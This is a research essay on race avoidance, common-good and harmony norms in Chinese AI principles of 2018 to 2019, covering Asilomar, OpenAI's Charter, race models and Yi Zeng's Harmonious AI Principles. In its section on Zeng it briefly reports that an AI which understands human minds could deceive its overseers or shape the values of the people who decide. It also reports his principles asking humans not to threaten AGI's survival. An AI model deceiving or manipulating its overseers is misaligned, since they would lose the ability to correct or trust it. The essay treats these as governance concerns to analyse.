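# Race Avoidance and Harmony in Chinese AI Principles, 2018 to 2019

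## Race avoidance, common benefit and harmony before 2018

AI principles are short, itemised and usually non-binding statements of how people should develop, use or govern artificial intelligence. Researchers, companies and governments published dozens of them in the second half of the 2010s. Chinese scientists, companies and an expert committee under China's science ministry added their own in 2018 and 2019. Some of the Chinese texts contained two norms already familiar from Western texts. The first, race avoidance, is that AI developers or states should cooperate so that competition does not make them neglect safety. The second, the common-good norm, is that advanced AI should benefit all humanity rather than one state or organisation.

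In July 2017 the State Council, China's chief administrative body, issued a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set a goal of reaching world-leading levels in AI by 2030. In May 2019 the Beijing AI Principles called for cooperation "to avoid malicious AI race". A government that wants to finish first has no obvious use for a norm against racing. The drafters may have meant what they wrote, borrowed it, or seen it as a way to gain influence abroad, and more than one of these may be true. The call is less puzzling, though, given how little the Western clauses on racing required of anyone.

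### The Asilomar clauses

The best-known Western source for both norms is the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles. The institute, a think tank founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from technology, brought researchers and company leaders together at Asilomar in California in January 2017. According to the institute's account, *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers condensed existing reports into a draft, surveyed the participants before the meeting, had small groups revise the items there, and then polled everyone on each surviving version. Every item on the final list had the support of at least 90 percent of the participants. Such a high threshold favours wording that almost no participant would object to, which may be why the clauses on racing are so mild.

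Clause 5, "Race Avoidance", is a single sentence: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It addresses teams, in practice laboratories and firms, and does not mention states. It is also narrower than its heading suggests, since teams may still compete as hard as they like if they do not save time on safety. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, a commentary for the institute, Conn (2017) wrote that the first team to reach a breakthrough gains money, prestige and market power, so developers have plenty of incentive to hurry.

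The gap between heading and clause is wider in one Chinese translation. A bilingual copy of the *Asilomar AI Principles* on a computer science website of Shanghai Jiao Tong University translates "Race Avoidance" as *bimian jingzheng* (避免竞争), which means "avoid competition". Chinese has a closer word for a race, *jingsai* (竞赛), which the same copy uses in clause 18, on the arms race. Someone who read only the Chinese heading would think the norm was against competition itself, which few companies anywhere would accept. The copy has no date and no named translator, so it is evidence of how the clause could change in translation, but not of what anyone in Beijing had read by 2018.

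Clause 18 has the heading "AI Arms Race" and the text "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Its drafters did not specify who should avoid it, but the demand only makes sense for states and their armed forces. The heading is again broader than the text. Lethal autonomous weapons choose and attack human targets without a person deciding on each attack, so the clause does not cover a contest between two countries for the most capable general AI, or military AI for planning or intelligence. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed the principles, said in the institute's account that militaries around the world were already in such a race.

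Clause 22 covers AI systems that could become dangerous even without a race. These are systems designed to improve themselves recursively, with each version helping to build a better one, or to copy themselves, in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. Such systems "must be subject to strict safety and control measures", but the clause does not ban them. Again, it does not specify who must apply the measures, though the duty would fall first on whoever builds the system. The word "must" is stronger than the "should" used in the clauses on racing.

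Clause 23, "Common Good", is the only one of the four to mention states. It says that developers should build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) only to serve widely shared ethical ideals and to benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization". This is a cosmopolitan norm, concerned with humanity as a whole rather than the citizens of one state, and taken literally it rules out a national project for national advantage. But it applies only to superintelligence. For ordinary AI, the list has only the softer clauses 14 and 15, on benefiting as many people as possible and sharing prosperity broadly. Even clause 23 is somewhat weaker in the Shanghai copy, where the Chinese sentence reads more like a description than a prohibition. It states that the development of superintelligence *is* for the benefit of all humanity, while the English has "should only".

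### The OpenAI Charter

In its Charter of April 2018, fifteen months after Asilomar, OpenAI turned both norms into promises about its own conduct. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported on the Charter as a new document. The common-good norm was already in circulation before Asilomar. OpenAI had started in December 2015 as a non-profit with the goal of advancing AI in the way most likely "to benefit humanity as a whole", according to the press release quoted in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), published by the Future of Life Institute. The Charter dates from the same year as the first Chinese principles, so it had much less time to influence them than Asilomar did.

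OpenAI's Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI committed to using any influence it gained over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It also wrote that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity.

The Charter's more unusual promise is that OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if it was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a competition without time for adequate precautions. It would settle the details case by case, with "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The Charter thus envisages an end to the competition itself, which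 goes further than the call for care among competitors in clause 5 of Asilomar. However, the promise binds only OpenAI, which also decides which rivals are value-aligned. The Charter gives no test for the term and does not mention a rival's nationality, so it leaves open whether a Chinese laboratory could ever have qualified. When OpenAI later explained the structure of OpenAI LP, its profit-making arm, it said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned, safety-conscious organisation even if its investors received reduced payouts or none.

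On the same page, under "Technical leadership", OpenAI said it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy for safety would not be enough. OpenAI thus combined ambition with restraint, as groups in Beijing soon would. Its reason, that those who are behind have little say over the rules, is one a Chinese planner could also have given.

The promise has since become less prominent. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), gave five principles for the company, and the stop-and-assist pledge is not among them. He expected instead that OpenAI would at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Altman did not write that the new principles replaced the Charter, which was still on the company's website in June 2026.

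### Why a race could lower safety

Clause 5 and the Charter both assume that competition makes developers less careful. That assumption needs an argument, because careless firms lose customers and face lawsuits, and drug companies still run trials when they are in a hurry. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written at OpenAI, that regulation, liability and informed buyers had penalized firms for their failures in older industries, but that these pressures were still weak in AI. When these pressures are weak, spending a month on testing mainly gives rivals time to get ahead.

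As an example, suppose two developers, A and B, can each be careful or cut corners. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the payoffs below to set out the case for racing, which it rejects. The paper's two options are racing and not racing, but the payoffs fit the choice between cutting corners and being careful equally well. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
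|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cuts corners** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The two developers face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer joint caution (3 each) to joint carelessness (2 each). But if B is careful, A gets 4 by cutting corners and 3 by being careful. If B cuts corners, A gets 2 by doing the same and nothing by being careful. A therefore does better by cutting corners whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both cut corners and end up with 2 each.

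A published statement of principles changes no payoffs by itself. It can at most raise *p*, the probability A assigns to B being careful. Following the method of Askell and colleagues, A should be careful only if the expected payoff from care, 3*p*, exceeds the expected payoff from cutting corners, 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*). That would require *p* to be greater than 2, which is impossible, so A will cut corners however credibly B promises caution. If fines, lawsuits or the fear of an accident reduce the payoff from cutting corners while B is careful from 4 to 2.5, the condition becomes 3*p* > 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which holds when *p* is above 0.8. Greater trust in B can then change A's choice. A statement of principles therefore has a chance of working only where something else has already made cutting corners less attractive.

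Askell and colleagues argued that cooperation often cannot begin until each side knows that the other shares its concern, and that misunderstandings about this are especially important to avoid between countries with different languages and cultural frames of reference. A Chinese text against a malicious race, published in English, could make that concern known abroad even if it bound no one. They also insisted that firms can cooperate on safety while still competing. Firms can keep to a common level of caution and compete on everything else, which is also how clause 5 of the Asilomar principles reads. On this view, a state can pursue world leadership and endorse race avoidance without contradicting itself.

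Whether AI development has the form shown in the table is disputed. Askell and colleagues conceded that being first may not bring much advantage, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and that a race with no finishing line gives the players many rounds in which to build trust or retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum went further, arguing that racing towards AGI raises the risk of catastrophe so much, even for the winner, that it is in nobody's interest. Racing might make sense for a state whose rival was certain to race, but they thought it implausible that a rival would be certain to do so, and noted that a state's own conduct influences what its rival does. If they are right, the game looks more like the second version above, and words matter more than advocates of racing suppose.

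*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model that includes the number of competing teams and the enmity between them. Each of *n* teams has some capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity *e* measures how bad it is for a team if another one succeeds. At 0 the team does not care, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the equilibrium level of safety is *s* = *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1, where *μ* is how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and five teams choose one fifth, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. With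 half the enmity, two teams choose full safety.

The model is crude, since the first AI decides everything and the teams differ only in skill, but it gives a reason for the two kinds of promise in the Western texts. OpenAI's offer to join a rival near the goal would reduce the number of teams, and language about humanity as a whole could reduce enmity if people believe it. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust "between nations and groups" and merging projects. One of their results fits less well with the spirit of Asilomar, whose clause 4 calls for transparency among researchers. In the model, teams that know nothing about capabilities are always safer than teams that know their own or everyone's.

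Evidence on how people behave in such a race is recent and thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a two-player game of at least five rounds. A "Safe" move took a player forward one step. An "Unsafe" move took them forward one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff, but it added to their risk of a setback after winning or drawing, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference, and neither did the players' attitudes to risk. In an unplanned analysis, an unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round predicted an unsafe move by the player. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was statistically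 significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. Advocates of race avoidance fear this pattern, in which carelessness on one side encourages it on the other. However, the findings are exploratory and need repeating, and the players were individuals in a game, not laboratories or governments.

### The Chinese plan of 2017

China's leaders saw the competition much as Conn had described it, but with states competing instead of firms, and they believed China had to catch up. *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) traces the new urgency partly to March 2016, when a Google DeepMind program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. More than 280 million people in China watched, and two government insiders likened the event to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. The plan of July 2017 opens with the aim "to build China's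 first-mover advantage" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). In the models above, such an advantage is what makes a race dangerous. According to the plan, AI had become "a new focus of international competition", and China still lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

The plan called for Chinese AI to be in step with the most advanced countries by 2020, to achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The core industry was to grow over the same period from 150 billion yuan to more than 1 trillion. Roberts and colleagues called the plan a "wish list" with strong incentives, which Beijing left to companies and local governments to carry out, and cautioned against reading it as a set of orders.

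The State Council also set an ethical target for each of the three dates: initial ethical norms in some areas by 2020, a first system of laws and norms by 2025 and a more comprehensive one by 2030. In the part on "guarantee measures" it asked for a code of conduct for people who design AI products, and promised that China would "actively participate in global governance of AI" and deepen cooperation on international rules. The heading there refers to laws and ethical norms "that promote the development of AI", so ethics was one of the plan's conditions for growth. Roberts and colleagues concluded that China meant to become a leader in defining the norms as well as in building the technology.

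A Chinese document on AI ethics was therefore something the 2017 plan had ordered. The plan does not explain why some of these documents included a norm against racing, but official worries may have contributed. Roberts and colleagues found senior Chinese officials concerned that military AI could cause accidental escalation or an arms race, the subject of Asilomar's clause 18. They also found reasons for doubt, because the ban on lethal autonomous weapons that China supported covered their use but not their development or production, and applied only to a very narrow class of fully autonomous weapons.

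### Harmony and the community of common destiny

Chinese authors writing about humanity and cooperation could draw on an established Chinese vocabulary. *Hexie*, or harmony, is an old philosophical ideal of different things existing together in good order, and by 2018 it had been official language for more than a decade. Hu Jintao, who led the Communist Party from 2002 to 2012, made a "harmonious society" the goal of domestic policy in 2004 and proposed a "harmonious world" at the United Nations in 2005. In 2012 the Party included harmony among its twelve "core socialist values". Chinese internet users also used the word ironically, saying that a deleted post had been "harmonised".

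The "community of common destiny" is a Chinese foreign-policy phrase for interests that all countries share. Hu Jintao applied it to all mankind in his report to the Party congress in November 2012, and his successor Xi Jinping used it in Moscow in March 2013, on his first trip abroad as president. Official translators later preferred "a community with a shared future for mankind", but the Chinese term, *renlei mingyun gongtongti*, stayed the same. Xi devoted a speech to it at the United Nations in Geneva on 18 January 2017, and China added the phrase to the preamble of its constitution in March 2018.

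Both formulas are older than the Asilomar principles, so when a Chinese text of 2018 or 2019 promises that AI will benefit all humanity, the promise may draw on Asilomar, Xi's speeches, or both, and the wording alone will seldom show which. A clause on AI developers racing one another is better evidence of Asilomar's influence, because neither official phrase contains anything so specific. Asilomar's clause 23 also contrasts humanity with "one state or organization", while the community of common destiny is a community of states, each of which keeps its sovereignty and its interests. A text based on the Chinese formula can therefore be written on behalf of all mankind without requiring any government to give up an advantage.

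Four terms help to separate these questions. An echo is a similarity in wording or content between two texts, whatever its cause. Norm diffusion is the spread of a norm from one community to another through contact, imitation, persuasion or pressure. Localisation occurs when local actors reshape a foreign norm to fit local beliefs and interests. Decoupling is adopting a norm in words without changing practice. An echo can be identified from the texts alone, but establishing any of the others requires dates, contacts between people, or a record of what the signatories did afterwards.

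The main Chinese documents, in order of date, are these:

- **2018:** the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles of Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- **2018 to 2019:** the codes of Chinese technology companies, Tencent among them, and pledges for the industry as a whole.
- **May 2019:** the Beijing AI Principles, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research body that includes leading companies and Beijing universities.
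- **June 2019:** eight governance principles from a national expert committee that, according to Roberts and colleagues, the science ministry had established in March.
- **October 2023:** the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative, which it followed in July 2025 with a proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization.

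## The Harmonious AI Principles and the catalogue of world principles, 2018

Yi Zeng wrote the earliest of these documents, the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles. *Ethical Principles, Norms and Specifications*, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's list of texts that its scientists worked on, credits him as the sole author. Zeng works on brain-inspired AI, or programs modelled on how human and animal brains work, at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In the same year, his group also began to collect the principles that others had published and compared its own text with them.

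### Zeng's career and contacts

Zeng came to ethics from computer science. The *Research Interests* page on the website of BrainCog, his main brain-modelling project, lists his work from 2008 to 2011 on a European-funded system for searching and reasoning over data and, from 2013, on a database that linked findings from neuroscience. The catalogue of principles, which he dates from October 2018, applied much the same technique to ethics.

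By then Zeng had contacts in both the Chinese government and Western research on AI risk. According to BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, in 2018 he became an invited expert at a research centre of China's science ministry and joined the advisory board of a University of Cambridge project on AGI and its risks. He was also a fellow at the China centre of the American-founded Berggruen Institute from 2018 to 2020, according to the institute's *Yi Zeng*. Norm diffusion requires some contact of this kind, and Zeng could have learned of race avoidance as easily in conversation as in print.

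In 2019 he joined the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, and he later served on expert groups at UNESCO and the United Nations. By April 2025 he was also founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to SCAI's speaker profile *Yi Zeng* (2025). He and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge also edit the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Translation Series on AI Ethics, Governance and Sustainable Development*, which introduces documents in several languages to foreign readers.

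### How the catalogue worked

*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) compared 27 proposals. Thirteen came from academia, non-profits and other non-governmental bodies, four from governments and ten from industry. The paper listed the Asilomar principles in the non-governmental group and OpenAI's Charter under industry, with a footnote saying that OpenAI called itself a non-profit. The Harmonious Principles were the only Chinese entry.

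The authors sorted the contents under ten topics and chose keywords for each by hand. The table gives some of them.

| Topic | Examples of keywords |
|---|---|
| Humanity | dignity, well-being, common good |
| Collaboration | cooperation, partnership, dialogue |
| Share | equity, inequality |
| Fairness | justice, bias, discrimination |
| Transparency | explainable, predictable, audit |
| Privacy | data protection, personal information |
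| Security | cyberattack, confidential |
| Safety | verification, human control |
| Accountability | responsibility |
| AGI/ASI (superintelligence) | AGI, superintelligence |

A search for these words alone would miss a text that made the same point in other words. The authors therefore widened the lists with word2vec, a method that turns each word into a vector, or list of numbers, according to the words that tend to appear near it. They used vectors that Google had trained on news. The similarity of two words with vectors **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

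cos *θ* = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The value is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each keyword, the authors ranked other words by this value and kept every word above the first one that plainly meant something else. This added "collaborate" and "collaborative" to "collaboration", and "unfair" to "fairness".

As the last example shows, the method can detect what topic a text discusses but not whether the text is for or against it. "Fair" and "unfair" are opposites, but they appear in similar sentences, so their vectors are close. A principle that rejected cooperation would still count towards collaboration. The measure of coverage is also generous, since a proposal counted as covering a topic if any word on the widened list appeared in it even once.

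One proposal covered all ten topics. The Harmonious Principles covered eight, which put them joint seventh, but they came only 16th by keywords because they went into little detail. The German software company SAP came tenth by keywords but joint 14th by topics, because it wrote a good deal about a few subjects and nothing about superintelligence. Zeng's group ranked its own text using topics it had chosen itself, which is not ideal, though its text did not rank especially well.

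Zeng and colleagues also compared the three kinds of publisher. Companies wrote more about collaboration and less about privacy and security, while governments wrote significantly less than academics about accountability. The finding about governments is weak because it rests on only four texts, two of them from the same Japanese ministry. Zeng and colleagues guessed that companies might mention collaboration so often because they had less of it than academics did. If so, how often a text refers to cooperation is poor evidence of how much its publisher cooperates. They were suggesting a form of decoupling, and two of them later worked on the Beijing AI Principles.

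The paper's main conclusion was that nobody should adopt any one of the 27 lists as it stood, because each had gaps. It called for a framework in which the lists would complete one another. The argument seems reasonable, but it also supports localisation. If even Asilomar, the best-known Western list, is only one partial contribution among many, a Chinese group has good reason to write its own list and take from Asilomar only what it wants.

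Zeng continued to maintain the catalogue. By April 2019, users could compare proposals by keyword, topic or paragraph, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019). According to Zeng's slides, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, it contained 76 proposals by the end of October 2020, and none covered more than 70 percent of a more detailed list of topics. Researchers were still using the catalogue in 2025 to compare principles across cultures.

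### Race avoidance as a kind of collaboration

The paper discusses racing only once, in a passage about ambiguous words that uses "race" as an example. A global union federation had used the word in a clause on bias by "gender, race, sexual orientation", while the Asilomar principles used it in "arms race" and in the heading of clause 5, which the paper misquotes as "race avoiding". The paper places the federation's use under fairness and the Asilomar use under collaboration, because the latter stands for competition "across researchers and nations".

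This remark, though minor, is good evidence about the origin of the race clause in the Beijing AI Principles. The paper dates from December 2018, five months before the Beijing text. Zeng was the lead author of the Beijing text, and Enmeng Lu, the paper's second author, took part in it. Both therefore knew the Asilomar clause and had OpenAI's Charter in their collection. This doesn't show that they copied either, because they had also read about two dozen other lists, and in the paper they explained what the Asilomar clause meant without recommending it.

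The paper's explanation also altered the norm slightly. It combines Asilomar's two clauses on racing into a single description of competition among researchers and nations, so the norm seems to cover a contest between states over ordinary AI, which neither clause covers. Clause 5 treats cooperation as a means to safety and could equally well have been filed under safety, but the paper puts it under "collaboration", which makes cooperation the subject. These changes may just be loose summary, but they moved race avoidance closer to the language of Chinese diplomacy, in which cooperation is good in itself.

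The science ministry helped to pay for this survey. The paper acknowledges support from the ministry's research centre on new-generation AI, under a project on "Key issues of Social Ethics for Artificial Intelligence". The State Council had asked in 2017 for initial ethical norms by 2020, so a survey of what foreigners had already written was an obvious first step. The grant does not show that officials chose the paper's conclusions, but it makes it hard to treat the Chinese principles as purely the private convictions of scientists or purely a government project, since the scientist who did the survey with ministry money had also joined a Cambridge advisory board on AGI.

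Others who used the catalogue could also leave out race avoidance. A Chinese engineering article, *中国人工智能的伦理原则及其治理技术发展* ("Ethical principles for AI in China and the development of governance technology"), credits researchers in Beijing with analysing more than 20 proposals and lists the proposals' shared themes as privacy, security, transparency, accountability and fairness. The list omits collaboration and AGI. The article focuses on techniques that engineers could build into models and products, and there is no obvious technique of this kind for persuading a rival to slow down.

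### From human-centred to harmonious design

The paper closes with three recommendations. The first is that academia and industry should take safety more seriously. The second is that people who write principles should plan for AGI and superintelligence, which most of the 27 texts ignored. The third is a move "From Human-centered to Harmonious Principle Design". The paper says existing principles focus on how AI could benefit people, and it calls for a design that considers "both human and future AI as cognitive living systems".

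In human-centred design, AI is an instrument and the only question is whom it serves, while in harmonious design, future AI is a party to a relationship and may have claims of its own. Among the 27 texts, the engineers' association IEEE took the opposite view, that AI should always be subordinate to human judgment and control, and IBM denied that its systems would realistically become conscious. But Zeng's idea had at least one foreign precedent, which his group had catalogued. In 2017, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence had written of AI as a possible "member or a quasi-member of society".

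Zeng calls the goal "optimizing symbiosis", a phrase the Beijing AI Principles also use. He means that humans, AI and nature should live together to their mutual benefit. In an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations, reported that Zeng explained the idea by the Chinese principle of harmony, under which all forms of life evolve in harmony rather than in competition. The catalogue had the same purpose and was meant to link lists of principles without any one of them prevailing. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Projects* states that "Linking and synthesis are for Optimizing Symbiosis".

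*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* gives the scores of the Harmonious Principles but none of their clauses. Zeng, Lu and Kang Sun explained the idea behind them at length in 2023, in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*. That text has eleven principles for AGI and superintelligence, six for humans and five for both. Because it came later, it is a guide to what Zeng meant in 2018 only where it agrees with the earlier recommendation.

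Many of the duties come in pairs. AI should respect human privacy, and humans should respect the privacy of AI as long as human safety is not in question. AI should not harm humans or stand by while others harm them. Humans should not threaten the survival of AGI or superintelligence as a group for overall human benefit, unless its existence poses an extreme risk to human existence. Under the rule on empathy, humans should not do to other kinds of life what they would not want done to themselves. This extends a saying of Confucius to machines. AI systems would also take part in writing the laws of the shared society.

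None of this gives present-day chatbots any rights. The Harmonious AI Principles class today's systems as lifeless "machine intelligence" and simply define AGI and superintelligence as alive. Whether any system will ever belong in the second class is an open question. The Principles also infer that a superintelligence will probably surpass humans in empathy and altruism, because by definition it surpasses them in every cognitive ability. This inference is weak, since a system could be excellent at working out what people feel and have no concern for them.

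Zeng has since acknowledged much of this problem. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) pointed out that an AI that understands human minds well could use that understanding to deceive its overseers. They proposed that developers try to build AI with a sense of self and real empathy, from which moral conduct might follow, and also keep it under outside supervision, with automated tools to find and correct its faults. Humans and AI would shape the values of the shared society together, but the supervision rests on a "human-centered ultimate decision".

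Zeng had thus come closer to the IEEE's position on who decides than his language of partnership suggests, but he had not come closer to it on values. Zeng and colleagues held that forcing human values on a superintelligence would not work and that human values must also adapt. Zeng wrote in an undated set of slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, that "we also need beneficial human". But a superintelligence able to influence human values could also influence the humans who make the final decision. The 2025 paper proposes continual mutual adjustment, but it has no test for telling a change of mind that people reached freely from one that an AI induced.

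In a lecture in Beijing in November 2025, Zeng again treated partnership with AI as a long-term hope and called for control in the meantime. Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* reports that he said AI might stay a tool, become a partner or turn into an adversary, depending on how people build it now. He compared humans facing a superintelligence to ants facing humans, and asked whether people who feared such a machine had ever thought of protecting ants. But he also said that AI should operate within set boundaries, as a tool that benefits humanity and ecology.

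### Harmony and sameness

In classical Chinese thought, harmony requires difference. The *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, contrast the gentleman, who harmonises without being the same (*he er bu tong*, 和而不同), with the petty man, who is the same without harmonising. In the *Zuo Zhuan*, an ancient chronicle, a duke of Qi remarks that one of his courtiers is in harmony with him, and his minister Yan Ying replies that the courtier merely agrees with him. Yan Ying compares harmony to a soup, for which the cook balances fish and meat with vinegar, salt and plums. He likens repeating the ruler's opinion to seasoning water with water, and says a minister should point out what is wrong in a plan the ruler favours.

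Zeng relies on this tradition in his 2020 slides, where he traces optimizing symbiosis to Confucian harmony and includes the slogan "Be in Harmony, yet be different!" He also appeals to *wa*, the Japanese counterpart of harmony, and to the African philosophy of ubuntu, in which a person exists through others. These ideas fit together less neatly than the slides imply. The definition of *wa* that Zeng reproduces describes "peaceful unity and conformity" in a group whose members put the community before their own interests, which is close to the sameness that Yan Ying objected to.

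A Confucian heritage also does not determine how a country will regard AI. In *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, Gal (2019) compared China, Japan and South Korea, which share that heritage, and found that each moved in its own way between viewing AI as a tool and viewing it as a partner. South Korea had taken a policy position against AI as a partner. The harmonious approach is therefore better described as Zeng's own reading of a tradition than as the view of East Asia.

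### Harmony and rivalry

Harmony and race avoidance both seem to recommend peace, but they apply to different situations. Race avoidance means that rivals who want the same prize don't sacrifice safety to get it. It can succeed even if they dislike each other and keep competing. Harmony is a good order among different parties that each have something to contribute, like the fish and plums in a soup, which don't compete with each other. Two laboratories that both want to build AGI first are much more alike than that, and telling them to value their differences does not remove their reason to hurry.

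Zeng (2021) tried to connect the two ideas in an opinion piece, a shorter version of which appeared in the Communist Party newspaper *Guangming Daily*. He argued that AI is not a zero-sum game and that the world would have several leading centres with different strengths. He credited the United States and Britain with originating the basic theories, Europe with doing the most on ethics, and Japan with understanding relations between people and machines, and he said China should help developing countries use the technology. He wrote that these centres should seek "harmony without uniformity", prevent "vicious competition" and encourage virtuous competition, such as contests between research groups on the same data and tasks.

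If each centre did a different job, none would lose much when another did well. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this would mean less enmity, and developers would choose more safety. But the argument depends on the division of labour, and a government that believes the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest has no reason to settle for a supporting role. The open contests among Zeng's examples of virtuous competition could also increase risk, because they show everyone who is ahead. In the model, developers who know their own or each other's capabilities take more risks than developers who know neither. Zeng could answer that open code also lets people around the world find and fix faults, a benefit the model leaves out.

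Zeng also read the 2017 plan as leaving room for other countries. DigiChina translates the plan's goal for 2030 as "the world's primary AI innovation center", while Zeng wrote of "a premier AI innovation center of the world" and added that no country could be the only one. Both versions are possible because Chinese has no articles and the plan's adjective, *zhuyao* (主要), can mean "main" or "major". On Zeng's reading, the plan hardly conflicts with the norm against racing. But the plan opens with the aim of building a first-mover advantage, which is harder to read as a wish to be one centre among several.

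The piece also had a diplomatic purpose. Zeng complained that some countries feared losing their lead and that others faced attempts to isolate them, and he ended with the official phrase "a human community with a shared future". China was losing access to foreign technology, so an appeal for harmony served its interests, though it may also have been sincere.

### The political objection

In Chinese politics, "harmony" has also been a name for silencing people, hence the joke that censored posts have been "harmonised". A comparison of Chinese and European attitudes from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute makes a more general objection. It describes Confucian government as for the people but not by them, and says harmony comes from controlling the "extreme passions of the citizenry" so that a ruling elite can carry out its aims. In that sense, software that finds and removes angry posts would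 count as harmonious AI.

Defenders can reply that this is what the classics condemn. A ruler who deletes criticism gets sameness, which Yan Ying thought worthless. Zeng's own conduct gives the reply some support. He has publicly criticised software, adopted by some Chinese schools and universities, that reads students' facial expressions in class. In the English version of his 2021 piece, he wrote that the software infringed students' privacy and that schools suspended it after education departments and members of the public spoke out. In this case objections from below improved the order, as the classical idea would suggest. But criticising a classroom product is much safer in China than criticising the state's own surveillance.

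The classical story also only partly supports the defenders' case. Yan Ying's dissenter is a minister who corrects the ruler from inside the court, and Yan Ying praises the result as calm government and a people with no wish to contend. The story therefore supports a duty for officials to object, but no right for ordinary people to do so. Zeng's 2023 symbiosis principles go further by including respect for everyone's autonomy, but they provide no procedure for challenging a decision made in the name of harmony. Asilomar's clause 23 is no better in this respect, because it doesn't specify who decides which ethical ideals are "widely shared", although that phrase, unlike "harmony", has no history as a euphemism for censorship.

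## Company codes and industry pledges, 2018 to 2019

Zeng wrote as a scientist with no product to sell, so a norm against racing would have constrained him little, though it could have constrained a technology company much more. Between May 2018 and July 2019, the search company Baidu, the games and messaging company Tencent and the facial recognition company Megvii each announced principles for AI. A group of experts in Shanghai and an industry alliance close to the government published their own. All these texts call for safety, most also call for some sharing of benefits, and the Shanghai text closely resembles an Asilomar clause on advanced AI. But the company codes and the alliance's pledge contain no norm against racing, and contemporary accounts of the Shanghai text do not mention one.

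### Baidu's four principles

Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, presented the company's principles on 26 May 2018 at a government data conference in Guizhou, according to TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology. A year later Baidu still had not published them as a document, and few people abroad knew of them. Li repeated them at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that September. They appear in Fujian University of Technology's *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*, a compilation of speeches from the conference:

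1. AI's highest principle is to be safe and controllable.
2. The vision for innovation is to give people more equal access to technological capability.
3. The value of AI is in teaching people and helping them grow, not in replacing or surpassing them.
4. The ultimate ideal is to bring humanity more freedom and possibilities.

The second principle is a mild version of the common-good norm. It also suited Baidu's business, because Baidu ran AI platforms and wider access meant more users. In the same speech Li said that only a few companies could build such platforms and that the rest should use existing ones.

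Taken literally, the third principle would forbid superintelligence, which even the Asilomar principles do not do. Li probably meant something more ordinary, since he went on to discuss unemployment and did not mention AGI. He also urged companies to adopt AI as quickly as possible and "win at the starting line", and warned that a new generation of firms would replace those that were too slow.

In March 2019, Li, who was also a national political adviser, asked for government-led research into AI ethics. According to Xinhua's *Baidu CEO wants ethics research in AI strengthened* (2019), he argued that only with sound ethical norms "can we reap more benefits from AI". The State Council had taken the same view in 2017, when it listed ethics among the conditions for the industry's growth.

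### Tencent and the "Olympics" of AI

Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, spoke just before Li in Shanghai and presented his principles as questions, asking whether AI could become knowable, controllable, available and reliable. Under "controllable", he asked how to stop AI from harming individuals or humanity as a whole, and whether a particular person should still be responsible for its decisions. Under "available", he asked whether as many people as possible could use AI and share its benefits.

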